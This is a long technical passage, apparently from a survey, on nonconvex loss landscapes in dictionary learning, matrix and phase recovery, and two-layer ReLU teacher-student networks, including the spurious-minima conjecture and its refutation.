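Sun and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds in any dimension and with finitely many samples. They described q near the solution eₙ by the vector w of its first n − 1 coordinates, so ‖w‖ measures the distance from the solution. For some constant c > 0, the landscape has three regions.

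| Range of ‖w‖ | What the loss does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.18μ | strongly convex, with every curvature at least cθ/μ |
| 0.18μ to 0.022 | rises away from the solution with slope at least cθ |
| 0.022 to √(1 − 1/(4n)) | curves downwards along w, with curvature at most −cθ |

Only the smallest region can contain a minimum, and it contains exactly one. The corresponding regions around all 2n solutions cover the sphere, because every unit vector has a coordinate with absolute value at least 1/√n. The proof first establishes the slopes and curvatures of the population loss, then shows that the sample averages stay close to them everywhere if there are enough samples.

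The population landscape is therefore benign. With finite data, f has exactly 2n local minima, each within about 0.09μ of a correct answer, but their losses can differ slightly. If they do, all but the lowest pair are, strictly speaking, spurious, but they are harmless because each gives a close approximation to a row of X.

### From one row to the whole dictionary

*Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere II* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2015) gives an algorithm that uses this landscape. At each step, their trust-region method uses the gradient and Hessian to approximate the loss by a quadratic function, then minimises that function within a small distance of the current point. Near a saddle, the quadratic is lowest along a direction of negative curvature, so the method moves away from the saddle. It reaches a minimum from any starting point in polynomially many steps.

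The smoothing shifts the minimum slightly away from the correct direction. To correct this, Sun and colleagues replaced the sphere with the plane of vectors q satisfying rᵀq = 1, where r is the approximate answer, and minimised the sum of the absolute values of the entries of qᵀY on that plane. This is a linear program. With high probability, its solution is exactly right, up to scale, if r is within about 5 degrees of the correct direction.

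Deflation recovers the remaining rows by restricting q to directions orthogonal to the solutions already found. For an orthogonal dictionary, this leaves a dictionary-learning problem of the same kind with one dimension fewer. Correcting each solution before removing it keeps errors from accumulating, which can happen when approximate components are subtracted from a tensor. Once all of X is known, solving Y = AX for A gives the dictionary.

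A dictionary that is complete but not orthogonal needs preprocessing. Suppose A = diag(10, 1) and each code has one nonzero entry. The loss without smoothing is then proportional to 10|cos t| + |sin t|. The solution at t = 0 is still a local minimum, but its basin extends less than 6 degrees to either side instead of 45. Preconditioning removes this distortion by multiplying Y by

(YYᵀ/(pθ))^(−1/2).

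For large p, XXᵀ/(pθ) is close to the identity, so YYᵀ/(pθ) is close to AAᵀ. The preconditioned data are therefore close to data generated by the orthogonal dictionary (AAᵀ)^(−1/2)A. The error grows with the condition number κ of A, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value.

### What the theorem requires

The landscape theorem holds for θ below 1/2, and the full dictionary can be recovered for θ below 1/3. A constant fraction of the entries in each code can therefore be nonzero. This was the main advance over earlier efficient methods, which allowed only about √n nonzero entries. In 10,000 dimensions, the limit rises from about 100 nonzero entries to more than 3,000.

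The required number of samples is polynomial but very large. For an orthogonal dictionary it is of order

n³ log(n/(μθ))/(μ²θ²),

and μ must be at most of order n^(−5/4). For fixed θ this comes to about n^5.5 samples, apart from logarithms. A general complete dictionary needs about n⁹κ⁸. With all constants and logarithms set to 1, the smaller figure is 8.6 billion for the 64-dimensional patches in the image experiment, which used 4,096. The bound on the number of trust-region steps grows like n¹³ for the largest permitted μ. Sun and colleagues call their step count pessimistic and suspect that the sample size could also be reduced.

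Independence of the code entries seems to matter less than sparsity. Sun and colleagues plotted the population loss in three dimensions for codes with correlated entries, and the familiar landscape appeared as long as the codes were sparse. Independence without sparsity is not enough to make the correct answers minima. If the entries of x are independent and uniform between −½ and ½, the average of |qᵀx| is 0.25 when q picks out one entry and about 0.23 when q mixes many entries equally, so the correct answers are maxima.

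### Gradient descent from a random start

The trust-region method must solve a subproblem involving the Hessian at every step. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Gradient Descent*, Gilboa, Buchanan and Wright (2018) proved that ordinary gradient descent on the sphere also works for orthogonal dictionaries, although the number of saddles is exponential in n.

They began with a simpler loss, Σ h(qᵢ), which corresponds to codes with a single nonzero entry. It has the same 3ⁿ − 1 critical points as the fourth-power function with orthogonal components, and only the 2n correct answers are minima. If h is replaced by the absolute value, gradient flow changes the size of each nonzero entry at the rate

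|qᵢ| (|q₁| + … + |qₙ|) − 1.

Every entry loses size at the same constant rate, but larger entries gain more. Subtracting the rates for the two largest entries shows that the gap between them grows exponentially, at a rate of at least 1. Descent can converge to a saddle only if two or more entries are exactly tied for largest at the start. From any other start, it moves steadily away from such ties, which rules out the compounding delays in Du and colleagues' construction.

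The full dictionary loss has no such exact formula, but Gilboa and colleagues proved that the relative gap between the two largest entries still grows geometrically. If the gap starts at ζ or more, the time spent near saddles increases only with log(1/ζ). The probability that a random start has a gap smaller than ζ is at most 2ζ log n. For n = 100 and ζ = 0.001, this bound is less than 1 per cent.

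With the largest permitted μ, their theorem bounds the number of steps needed to come within order μ of a solution by about n^3.5, up to logarithms. The trust-region bound is far larger, at n^13, and each trust-region step takes more computation. The theorem covers recovering one column at a time, so learning the whole dictionary still takes repeated runs or deflation.

### All the columns at once

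Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group*, avoided this repetition by searching for an entire orthogonal matrix W. They maximised the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of WY. For Bernoulli–Gaussian codes the average of this sum is

3pθ[(1 − θ)‖WA‖₄⁴ + θn],

where ‖WA‖₄⁴ is the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of WA. As in tensor decomposition, the fourth powers in each row have the largest sum when only one entry is nonzero, so the global maxima of the average are exactly the matrices W that recover A up to order and sign.

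With finite data, on the order of θn² log n/ε² samples are enough for every global maximum to have an average squared error per column of order ε, for fixed θ. This is far fewer than the n^5.5 in the theorem of Sun and colleagues, but the guarantee is weaker because it does not exclude spurious local maxima, and so does not show that an algorithm will find a global one.

Each step of the algorithm of Zhai and colleagues cubes every entry of WY, multiplies the result by Yᵀ, and takes the nearest orthogonal matrix as the new W. The cubing plays the same role as in the power method for tensors. For the population objective in two dimensions, WA is a rotation or a reflection, and each step cubes the tangent of its angle, so the algorithm converges to a correct answer unless the angle starts at exactly 45 degrees.

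Zhai and colleagues proved that the method converges equally fast in any dimension once it is close to a solution. They proved global convergence only for n = 2 and conjectured it for larger n. In their simulations, the method reached the correct solution under a broad range of conditions and was much faster than existing algorithms.

### More columns than dimensions

Many applications use an overcomplete dictionary, which has more columns than dimensions (m > n). The row space of Y then has at most n dimensions and in general contains none of the m rows of X, so the reduction to sparse vectors fails. In *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning*, Qu, Zhai and colleagues (2019) searched for the columns of A directly by maximising the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of qᵀY over unit vectors q.

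They assumed that the columns a₁, …, aₘ have unit length and form a tight frame, meaning that AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity. The population objective is then, up to constants, Σ (aᵢᵀq)⁴, the same function as in overcomplete tensor decomposition. They also required the coherence, the largest absolute inner product between two different columns, to be small. Under these conditions, with θ below 1/3 and on the order of n⁶ samples, up to logarithmic factors, every critical point is either a strict saddle or close to some ±aᵢ.

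Unlike Ge and Ma's result for random components, this theorem covers the whole sphere, but it allows m to be at most about 3n, a limit approached only as the coherence goes to zero. With the theorem's constants, m = 2n requires a coherence below about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which 2n unit vectors can achieve only if n exceeds about 30 billion. The theorem therefore shows that overcomplete dictionaries can have a good global landscape, but it does not apply to any of ordinary size. It also gives no convergence rate and guarantees only approximate recovery, to within about 8 degrees for the smallest permitted value of one of its constants.

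Experiments succeeded well beyond m = 3n. Descent on the population objective from random starts found a column of the dictionary for m up to about n², and order m log m independent runs recovered the entire dictionary in tests with n = 64. Qu and colleagues thought it more likely that there are no spurious minima than that they exist and descent avoids them, but could not prove it.

The result is weaker for convolutional dictionaries, whose columns are shifted copies of a few short filters. Preconditioning makes such a dictionary a tight frame, but its columns may have unequal lengths, so spurious minima could exist in part of the sphere. The algorithm avoids that part by starting from a preconditioned data vector, which is close to a combination of a few columns if its code is sparse enough.

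*Iterative Atom Refinement* (2026) introduces a different kind of method, which refines one column of the dictionary at a time using correlations with the data. Its main theorem gives a number of independent random starts that is enough to recover the entire dictionary with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ, for a chosen t. The proof tracks the algorithm's progress and does not rely on a benign loss landscape.

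A good landscape is also of little use if the loss has wrong global minima. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) studies dictionaries that researchers learn from the internal activity of neural networks to explain what the networks compute. An encoder produces the codes, and a decoder reconstructs the activity from them. The true features give a loss near zero if they overlap little, but learned features that match none of them can also do this, so an algorithm that always reached the lowest loss could still return the wrong dictionary.

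## The assumptions the four results share

Researchers proved the four sets of results separately and by different calculations, but from similar assumptions. Each theorem assumes a model that generates the data, measurements that are random or regular in some other way, enough samples, and a loss designed for the problem. The table compares the results in their basic form. In this section, n is the dimension of the problem and m is the number of samples or measurements.

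| | Phase retrieval | Matrix sensing and completion | Tensor decomposition | Dictionary learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | a vector x* | an n × n matrix M* of low rank r | n orthogonal unit vectors aᵢ | a square dictionary A and sparse codes X |
| Loss | squared error in the intensities | squared error in the measurements of UUᵀ; completion adds a penalty on long rows | −Σ (aᵢᵀu)⁴ for u on the unit sphere | smoothed absolute values of qᵀY for q on the unit sphere |
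| Data model | independent Gaussian measurement vectors, no noise | sensing: RIP with δ < ½; completion: incoherent M*, all entries equally likely to be observed | the exact fourth-order tensor | independent code entries, nonzero with probability θ < ½ and then Gaussian |
| Size condition | order n log n measurements (real signals) | sensing: order nr Gaussian measurements; completion: order n log n entries, for fixed rank, incoherence and condition number | none if the tensor is known exactly | about n^5.5 samples for an orthogonal A, up to logarithms |
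| Symmetry | sign, or a common phase for complex signals | rotations and reflections of the columns of U | order and signs | order and signs |
| What breaks when an assumption fails | with Fourier intensities, recovery is NP-complete in general | for δ ≥ ½ the landscape need not be benign; uneven sampling can create spurious minima | with more vectors than dimensions, the theorem for random vectors covers only part of the sphere | with dense Gaussian codes every q is equally good; with dense uniform codes the correct answers become maxima |

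### The data and the measurements

All four theorems assume that an exact answer exists, so that the correct solution minimises the loss, or very nearly does. In matrix recovery, moderate Gaussian noise only makes the answer less precise, but a few grossly wrong entries can do more damage. Josz and colleagues added large errors to some entries of fully observed rank-one matrices with 20 and 50 rows. Stochastic gradient descent failed to recover the original matrix when minimising the squared error, but could recover it exactly when minimising the sum of absolute errors, which gives outliers less weight. However, the absolute value has a kink at zero, and kinks cause a different difficulty, described below.

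The random sampling assumption can fail even when the data contain no errors. In *Non-Convex Matrix Completion Against a Semi-Random Adversary*, Cheng and Ge (2018) let each entry of a matrix be observed with probability at least p, instead of exactly p. The extra entries are correct, and they cannot harm the usual convex method because the true matrix M* also satisfies the constraints they add. But they can create a spurious minimum in the factorised loss.

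For example, let every entry of M* be 1, and divide the rows and columns into two equal groups. Suppose that entries within a group are seven times as likely to be observed as entries between groups. If u takes the value a on the first group and b on the second, the expected loss is proportional to

7(a² − 1)² + 7(b² − 1)² + 2(ab − 1)².

The correct answers (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have zero loss. At a = √0.75, b = −√0.75 the loss is 7, the gradient is zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues 28 and 48, so the point is a spurious local minimum. It sets the entries within groups to 0.75, which is close to correct, and the entries between groups to −0.75, which has the wrong sign. Descent would have to take b through zero to correct the sign, and this would increase the error in the within-group entries, which are weighted seven times as heavily. Cheng and Ge proved that such points remain local minima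 when all n entries of u can change separately, and that the minimum persists in a large enough random sample.

Counting the observations in each row and column would not reveal the problem, because every row and column has the same expected number. Starting from the leading singular vectors of the observed matrix, as many methods do, does not reliably fix it either. In a rank-two example of Cheng and Ge, the plane of the two leading vectors contains only one of the two correct directions.

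They fix this by reweighting the observed entries before running descent. They treat each entry as an edge between a row and a column, and compute weights that make the graph resemble a uniformly random one. Computing the weights takes time nearly proportional to the number of observed entries. With these weights every local minimum is close to M*, but the required p now grows as the sixth power of the rank, the incoherence and the condition number.

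### The choice of loss and the role of symmetry

Most of these problems have several reasonable losses with the same correct answers, and researchers chose or modified the loss to obtain a good landscape. For orthogonal tensors, the overlap penalty of Ge and colleagues has no spurious minima, but the ordinary squared error has some. Matrix completion needed a penalty on long rows, and Li, Cai and Wei reduced the influence of very large measurements in phase retrieval. The theorems therefore show that a suitable loss exists for each problem. The conjecture about ReLU networks is about the standard squared loss, which nobody had modified to improve its landscape.

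In their survey *From Symmetry to Geometry*, Zhang and colleagues connect the good landscapes to symmetry. The correct answers in each problem come in equivalent copies, related by sign flips, rotations or permutations, and natural losses have the same value at every copy. This makes the loss nonconvex, as in phase retrieval, where the origin lies between two equally good minima. (A symmetric function can be convex if its minimiser is unchanged by the symmetry, as with ‖x‖².)

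Symmetry also makes the slope vanish at certain points between the copies. If f(x) = f(−x) for every x, the gradient at 0 must be zero. Similarly, if exchanging two components leaves the loss unchanged, a point halfway between them has no slope towards either. In the four problems, the curvature at these points is negative towards the individual copies, so descent can move towards one of them. The saddles in matrix recovery fit the same pattern because they omit some of the correct eigenvectors, and adding one lowers the loss.

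Zhang and colleagues also found that critical points with higher loss tend to have more directions of negative curvature. When descent leaves one saddle along such a direction, it tends to reach the next saddle already displaced along a direction of escape. This helps explain why plain gradient descent is fast on phase retrieval and dictionary learning. The functions on which Du and colleagues proved exponential delay have their saddles arranged the opposite way.

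The kind of symmetry affects whether one can solve a convex problem instead of running descent on the nonconvex one. With rotational symmetry, one can often take M = UUᵀ as the unknown, which merges all the equivalent solutions into one and leads to a convex problem. Most problems whose symmetry consists of permutations and sign flips have no simple convex version, so a good nonconvex landscape matters more for them.

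The connection between symmetry and a benign landscape is an observed pattern, not a theorem. Symmetry can force the slope at a point to be zero, but it does not determine the sign of the curvature. For example, the function (t² − 1)²(t² + 0.1) is unchanged when t becomes −t. It has global minima at 1 and −1, but also a spurious minimum at 0, with value 0.1. In Cheng and Ge's example, the loss has the same symmetry whether the entries within groups have the same weight as the others or seven times as much, but the landscape is benign only with equal weights.

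Zhang and colleagues call their two main claims "only slogans" and give counterexamples. In clustering, relabelling the clusters doesn't change the loss. The landscape has no spurious minima for two balanced, identical clusters, but it provably has them for more than two. If the clusters are well separated, these minima split some true clusters among several centres and merge others under one. Relabelling a network's hidden neurons likewise doesn't change its output, so this symmetry alone could not settle the ReLU conjecture.

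Breaking a symmetry can also create spurious minima. In one form of blind deconvolution, the data consist of a short pulse repeated at a few unknown times, and the task is to find both the pulse and the times. Moving the pulse later within its window and all the times earlier by the same amount gives the same data. A window of fixed length cuts off the end of the shifted pulse, so it no longer fits perfectly, but there is still a local minimum near it. An algorithm can recover the exact pulse by first finding one of these minima and then refining it.

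### From the population loss to a finite sample

An empirical loss can have spurious local minima even if its value is everywhere close to that of a population loss that has none. For example, the function t² + 0.01 sin(1000t) differs from t² by at most 0.01, but its slope differs by as much as 10, and it has about 1,600 local minima between −5 and 5.

Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, therefore compared gradients and Hessians. For a loss with n parameters inside a ball of fixed radius, they proved that, with high probability, the empirical gradient and Hessian differ from their population values by at most a constant times

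√(n log m / m)

at every point of the ball at once. This requires m to be at least a constant times n log n. The gradients and Hessians for single data points must also not have heavy tails, and the Hessian must change at a bounded rate as the parameters move.

The bound must hold everywhere at once because the critical points of the empirical loss depend on the sample. A standard proof first bounds the error on a fine grid. The number of grid points is exponential in n, so the number of samples must grow with n. The proof then uses smoothness to extend the bound to the points in between. At a kink the gradient jumps, so its value at a grid point may differ greatly from its value nearby.

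The empirical loss keeps the landscape of the population loss if their gradients and Hessians are close and the population loss has some margin. Suppose every eigenvalue of the population Hessian is at least η in absolute value wherever the population gradient is no longer than ε. If the empirical gradient is within ε/2 and the empirical Hessian within η/2 of their population values, a saddle cannot turn into a minimum. Mei and colleagues proved that if the population gradient is also longer than ε on the boundary of the ball, the critical points of the two losses match one to one, minima with minima and saddles with saddles. With enough samples, the distance between matching points is also of order √(n log m/m).

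They applied the method to classification with a smooth threshold function, regression with outliers, and mixtures of two Gaussians. In the mixture problem, the empirical loss has exactly two minima, which differ only in the order of the Gaussians.

Sun and colleagues' proof for dictionary learning follows a similar route. Phase retrieval does not satisfy the conditions of the matching theorem. Its loss contains fourth powers of Gaussian variables, and these powers have tails too heavy for the theorem. Its saddles also form a sphere, with directions of zero curvature. Matrix recovery's solutions likewise form a continuous set when r ≥ 2. For these problems, researchers used one-sided bounds or RIP to control only the quantities their arguments needed.

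Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan studied problems where convergence of the gradient is enough in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization* (2018). They assumed that the population loss exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times a power of the gradient's length, which makes every critical point a global minimum. The error in the gradient is of order 1/√m, regardless of dimension, for certain smooth models with a single weight vector when the data and weights have bounded length.

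This fails for a single ReLU. Foster and colleagues considered the loss max(0, −y wᵀx) for a data vector x with label y = ±1, and constructed data for which a standard measure of the gradient's random fluctuation is of order √(n/m) when the number of samples m exceeds the dimension n. With n = 10,000, m = 1,000,000 and constants set to 1, this is 0.1, compared with 0.001 for a smooth model. If few data points lie close to the kink, the bound again doesn't depend on the dimension. But under one version of this condition it decreases only as m^(−1/12), so reducing it tenfold takes a trillion times as many samples.

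### Kinks can turn saddles into minima

A function has no single gradient at a kink. Its subdifferential there is the set of slopes of lines that touch the graph at that point without rising above it, such as the interval from −1 to 1 for |t| at 0. Tian and Royset (2025), in *Failure of uniform laws of large numbers for subdifferentials and beyond*, gave counterexamples to the uniform convergence of subdifferentials under natural assumptions, answering a question open for nearly two decades. Convergence does hold for some special classes of functions.

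Kinks do not always create spurious minima. When a rank-one matrix or tensor is fully observed without noise, Josz and colleagues proved that the sum of absolute errors has none. The difficulty arises when kinks combine with random sampling, as *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* shows. It concerns robust phase retrieval, which replaces the squared error with

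f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ |(aᵢᵀx)² − (aᵢᵀx*)²|.

The measurements are real, Gaussian and free of noise, and x* has length one. The population loss closely resembles that of ordinary phase retrieval. Its minima are x* and −x*, the origin is a local maximum, and the saddles form a sphere of radius about 0.44 in the subspace orthogonal to x*. At each saddle the curvature along x* is about −1.57, so the landscape is benign.

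By contrast, the empirical loss has a sharp spurious minimum with probability at least 0.136 in the limit of large m, for every fixed dimension n ≥ 4, so more data do not reliably remove these minima. Their expected number grows at least as fast as m^(n/2 − 1), which is proportional to m in four dimensions. As m increases, the minima constructed in the proof move closer to the sphere of saddles.

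The paper explains the cause with a function of one variable,

h(t) = −t² + c|t|,

where c is the average of m independent standard Gaussian variables. The population version is −t², which has a maximum at 0. In a sample, c is positive with probability one half, and |t| then outweighs t² close to 0, so the origin becomes a sharp local minimum. Increasing m makes c smaller but does not change the probability that it is positive. A smooth error of the same size would be harmless: −t² + ct still has a single maximum, shifted to c/2. The slopes of h do converge to those of −t² as m grows, so convergence of first derivatives is not enough to preserve the landscape.

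In robust phase retrieval, each measurement creates kinks where aᵢᵀx = ±aᵢᵀx*. A sharp minimum can form at a point where n of these kinks meet, provided they can balance the slope from all the other terms. The rate m^(n/2 − 1) comes from multiplying three factors:

- There are on the order of mⁿ ways to choose n measurements.
- The proof counts only meeting points within about 1/√m of the sphere of saddles, in both the direction of x* and the radial direction. A given meeting point satisfies this with probability of order 1/m.
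- Before division by m, the slope from the other terms has random fluctuations of order √m in each of n directions, while the n kinks can balance only a bounded amount. The probability that they succeed is of order m^(−n/2).

Rare samples with very many minima could by themselves make the average grow, so the proof also bounds the average squared count, which gives the probability of 0.136. This figure is probably conservative because the proof counts only some of the spurious minima. In the four-dimensional experiments, the estimated probability stayed above one half.

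These minima may still be too small to matter much in practice. In the one-variable example with m = 10,000, c is typically about 0.01 in size. When c is positive, the dip extends 0.005 to either side of 0 and is 0.000025 deep. The researchers also ran a subgradient method with added noise in 100 dimensions, starting near the sphere of saddles. The recovery rate rose sharply at about m = 4n and hardly depended on the starting distance from the sphere.

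The result also shows that theorems about escaping saddles are not enough to guarantee success. When m ≥ 2n, every critical point of the empirical loss is almost surely either a strict local minimum or a saddle that suitable noisy subgradient methods avoid, so success depends on missing the spurious minima. The proof keeps n fixed as m grows and does not determine how large m must be for a given n. The paper cites a 2024 proof by Zheng and Xue that the empirical loss becomes benign when its kinks are smoothed by a small fixed amount.

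## The conjecture for ReLU networks with squared loss

A ReLU neuron with weight vector w turns an input x into [wᵀx]₊ = max(0, wᵀx). Its output is zero on one side of the hyperplane wᵀx = 0 and grows linearly on the other. The networks in the conjecture add up the outputs of several such neurons. A fixed network, the teacher, generates the labels, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce them, so a perfect solution exists.

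Let the teacher have k neurons with weight vectors v₁, …, v_k in d dimensions, and let the student have n neurons with weight vectors w₁, …, wₙ. The entries of x are independent standard Gaussian variables. The population loss is

F(w₁, …, wₙ) = ½ E[(Σᵢ [wᵢᵀx]₊ − Σⱼ [vⱼᵀx]₊)²].

The conjecture concerns a student of matched width:

**If n = k, then F has no spurious local minima.**

Under the conjecture, every local minimum has zero loss. If the teacher's vectors are all different, there are at least k! such minima, because the student's neurons can match the teacher's in any order. The conjecture does not require the landscape to be benign. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) refuted it for k from 6 to 20. The teachers in that paper have orthonormal vectors, so the general claim is false even with that assumption.

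The networks have no bias terms, and every neuron's output has a fixed weight of 1. In experiments reported in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* (Tian, 2017), descent from small starting weights found the teacher's vectors when all the output weights were positive. It failed when some were negative, even though the student had the correct output weights from the start.

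### Similar claims about other losses and networks

With a finite training set, even a single neuron can have spurious minima. Suppose the only data point is x = 1 with label 1, so the loss is ½(1 − [w]₊)². Every negative w is a spurious local minimum, because the neuron outputs 0 and the loss is flat at ½, while w = 1 gives zero loss. The same happens in higher dimensions wherever wᵀx is negative for all the data points and a better fit exists. Gaussian inputs rule out such plateaus, because any nonzero w gives a positive output on half of all inputs. Finite-data counterexamples therefore did not settle the conjecture, even though *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) shows that spurious minima exist for almost all datasets.

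Very wide networks can avoid spurious minima, but "wide" has two meanings. The first is wide relative to the number of data points, N. *Benignity of loss landscape with weight decay requires both large overparametrization* (2025) studies two-layer ReLU networks on finite data, with a penalty on the squared weights. It divides the parameter space into regions according to which data points activate each neuron. Once the width is at least of order min(Nᵈ, 2ᴺ), where d is the input dimension, almost every region contains a global minimum and no spurious ones. This much width can be necessary, as it is for orthogonal data. With constants set to 1, the required width for 20 data points in 20 dimensions is about a million neurons.

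The other meaning compares the student with the teacher. Safran and Shamir conjectured that F might have no bad minima if n is sufficiently larger than k. Their conjecture concerns the same loss as the original one, but a counterexample with n = k does not refute it.

A broader conjecture is that, on typical data, all local minima of a deep network's loss are global or nearly so. Ge and Ma attribute it to Dauphin and colleagues (2014) and Choromanska and colleagues (2015). This conjecture is harder to test, because it depends on what counts as typical data and as nearly global. One small network with a bad minimum would not disprove it. Choromanska and colleagues assumed that the neurons activate independently, but Tian points out that neurons that receive the same input are highly dependent. Analyzing the Gaussian teacher–student problem requires no such assumption, because one can calculate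 its loss exactly.

### The loss in closed form

Expanding the square in F leaves averages of products of two neurons, such as E[wᵀx]₊[vᵀx]₊. Only the part of x in the plane of w and v affects this product. That part has a uniformly random direction and an average squared length of 2. Let θ be the angle between w and v, and let φ be the angle of x measured from w towards v. Both neurons are active when φ lies between θ − π/2 and π/2, an arc of length π − θ. The integral of cos φ cos(φ − θ) over this arc is ½[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]. Multiplying by 2‖w‖‖v‖ and dividing by the full circle, 2π, gives

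g(w, v) = E[wᵀx]₊[vᵀx]₊ = (1/2π) ‖w‖‖v‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

For unit vectors this equals 0.5 when they coincide, about 0.16 when they are orthogonal and 0 when they are opposite. The whole loss is

F = ½ Σᵢⱼ g(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σᵢⱼ g(wᵢ, vⱼ) + ½ Σᵢⱼ g(vᵢ, vⱼ).

It depends only on the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them. Tian derived the corresponding formula for the gradient. The part of the gradient that belongs to wᵢ is

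Σⱼ q(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σⱼ q(wᵢ, vⱼ), where q(w, u) = (1/2π)[(π − θ)u + ‖u‖ sin θ w/‖w‖]

and θ is now the angle between w and u. Averaging over Gaussian inputs smooths out the kinks of the individual neurons, so the gradient jumps only where a student vector is zero. Sampling kinks, which cause spurious minima in robust phase retrieval, therefore play no part in this conjecture.

For one neuron, the closed form settles the question. The loss is

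F(w) = ¼‖w‖² + ¼‖v‖² − g(w, v).

The derivative of sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ is −(π − θ) sin θ, which is negative for every angle strictly between 0 and π, so turning w towards v lowers the loss at these angles. Shrinking w lowers the loss if w points exactly away from v, and so does moving w towards v if w is zero. When the two vectors have the same direction, the loss is ¼(‖w‖ − ‖v‖)². The only local minimum is therefore w = v, and the conjecture is true for k = 1.

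With more neurons, the terms g(wᵢ, wⱼ) couple the student's vectors, so this argument no longer works. Suppose the teacher has two orthonormal vectors, v₁ and v₂. Tian proved that if both student vectors start at the same point on the line midway between them, descent converges to a saddle where each student vector equals about 0.534(v₁ + v₂). The loss there is 0.089, compared with 0.659 when both student vectors are zero. For larger networks, Safran and Shamir saw no way to solve the critical-point equations in closed form, and suspected that no closed-form solution exists.

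### Where the conjecture came from

Safran and Shamir refuted the general conjecture in the same paper that first called it a conjecture. They write that several recent papers had analysed such losses "in the hope of showing" that the losses have no spurious minima, but they do not name anyone who had proposed the conjecture. The earlier results they list cover a single neuron, assume that training starts close to a global minimum, or examine only part of the parameter space.

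The attribution for two neurons is more specific but doubtful. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit Tian's 2017 paper with conjecturing that F has no spurious local minima when k = 2. Tian's paper contains two numbered conjectures, both narrower than this one.

At a critical point, the gradient is zero for both student vectors. Tian used some of the resulting equations to eliminate the lengths of the student vectors. In a remaining equation, each teacher vector contributes its length times a function L₁₂ of the angles, and the two contributions must cancel. Tian's Conjecture 1 states that L₁₂ is positive if the teacher vector lies inside the cone between the two student vectors, and negative if it lies outside. Tian checked this on a grid of 10,000 × 10,000 angles and found no exception, but did not prove it.

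If Conjecture 1 holds, two student vectors that lie in the teacher's plane and point in different directions cannot form a critical point when the teacher vectors are both inside their cone or both outside it, because the two contributions would have the same sign and could not cancel. Tian left open the case where exactly one teacher vector is inside. The conjecture also does not cover student vectors outside the teacher's plane, so it would not by itself exclude spurious minima for two neurons.

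Conjecture 2 states that, with high probability, descent finds the teacher's vectors when it starts from a noisy version of a special point constructed from those vectors. This could be true even if spurious minima existed elsewhere. Tian's abstract for *Symmetry-Breaking Convergence Analysis of Certain Two-Layered Neural Networks with ReLU Nonlinearity* (2017) contains the phrase "without local minima", but the phrase describes convergence from one particular kind of starting point. The full two-neuron claim is a natural extension of Tian's questions, but Li and colleagues go further than these statements when they attribute it to Tian.

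The general claim is false, but the two-neuron claim has support in special cases. In 2018, Wu, Luo and Lee announced a proof for student vectors of length one in *No Spurious Local Minima in a Two Hidden Unit ReLU Network*. Li and colleagues removed that length restriction for unit teacher vectors at most 90 degrees apart, provided both student vectors are nonzero.

Some researchers doubted the general conjecture before it was refuted in December 2017. In November, Ge, Lee and Ma (2017) wrote in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design* that the natural squared loss has bad local minima. In their experiments, they trained student networks as wide as the teacher on fresh Gaussian samples at every step, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure. The test error still did not approach zero under various learning-rate schedules. They report the same difficulty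 even when the teacher's vectors are orthogonal, and even when the output weights are known or all equal to 1. Livni and colleagues had seen similar failures in 2014. Such failures suggest spurious minima but do not prove that they exist, because descent can also stall near a very flat saddle.

### The loss as a sum of tensor losses

Ge and colleagues also found a second formula for the loss, which links it to tensor decomposition. It uses the normalised Hermite polynomials, which begin

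h₀(z) = 1, h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2.

For a standard Gaussian z, the average of hₚ(z)h_q(z) is 1 if p = q and 0 otherwise. One can therefore write the ReLU as a sum, [z]₊ = Σₚ cₚhₚ(z), with fixed numbers cₚ called its Hermite coefficients. These polynomials have another useful property. For unit vectors u and v, the average of hₚ(uᵀx)h_q(vᵀx) is (uᵀv)ᵖ if p = q and 0 otherwise. It follows that

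E[uᵀx]₊[vᵀx]₊ = Σₚ cₚ²(uᵀv)ᵖ.

The number (uᵀv)ᵖ is also the inner product of the rank-one tensors u⊗ᵖ and v⊗ᵖ. Substituting this into each term of F and collecting the terms of the same order gives, for unit weight vectors,

F = ½ Σₚ cₚ² ‖Σᵢ wᵢ⊗ᵖ − Σⱼ vⱼ⊗ᵖ‖².

(Ge and colleagues define the loss without the factor ½.) Each term is the least-squares loss for decomposing a tensor of order p, and the same student vectors must fit the tensors of all orders at once. If the vectors do not have unit length, w⊗ᵖ becomes ‖w‖(w/‖w‖)⊗ᵖ, because a ReLU neuron's output is proportional to the length of its weight vector.

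The closed form supplies the weights cₚ². With t = cos θ, it is (1/2π)[√(1 − t²) + (π − arccos t)t] for unit vectors, and its power series begins

1/(2π) + t/4 + t²/(4π) + t⁴/(48π) + t⁶/(160π) + …

The coefficient of tᵖ is cₚ².

| Order p | Weight cₚ² | What the student has to match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159 | the total length of the teacher's vectors |
| 1 | 1/4 = 0.250 | the sum of the teacher's vectors |
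| 2 | 1/(4π) ≈ 0.080 | the matrix Σ vⱼvⱼᵀ, for unit vectors |
| 4 | 1/(48π) ≈ 0.0066 | the fourth-order tensor Σ vⱼ⊗⁴, for unit vectors |
| 6 | 1/(160π) ≈ 0.0020 | the sixth-order tensor Σ vⱼ⊗⁶, for unit vectors |
| 3, 5, 7, … | 0 | nothing |

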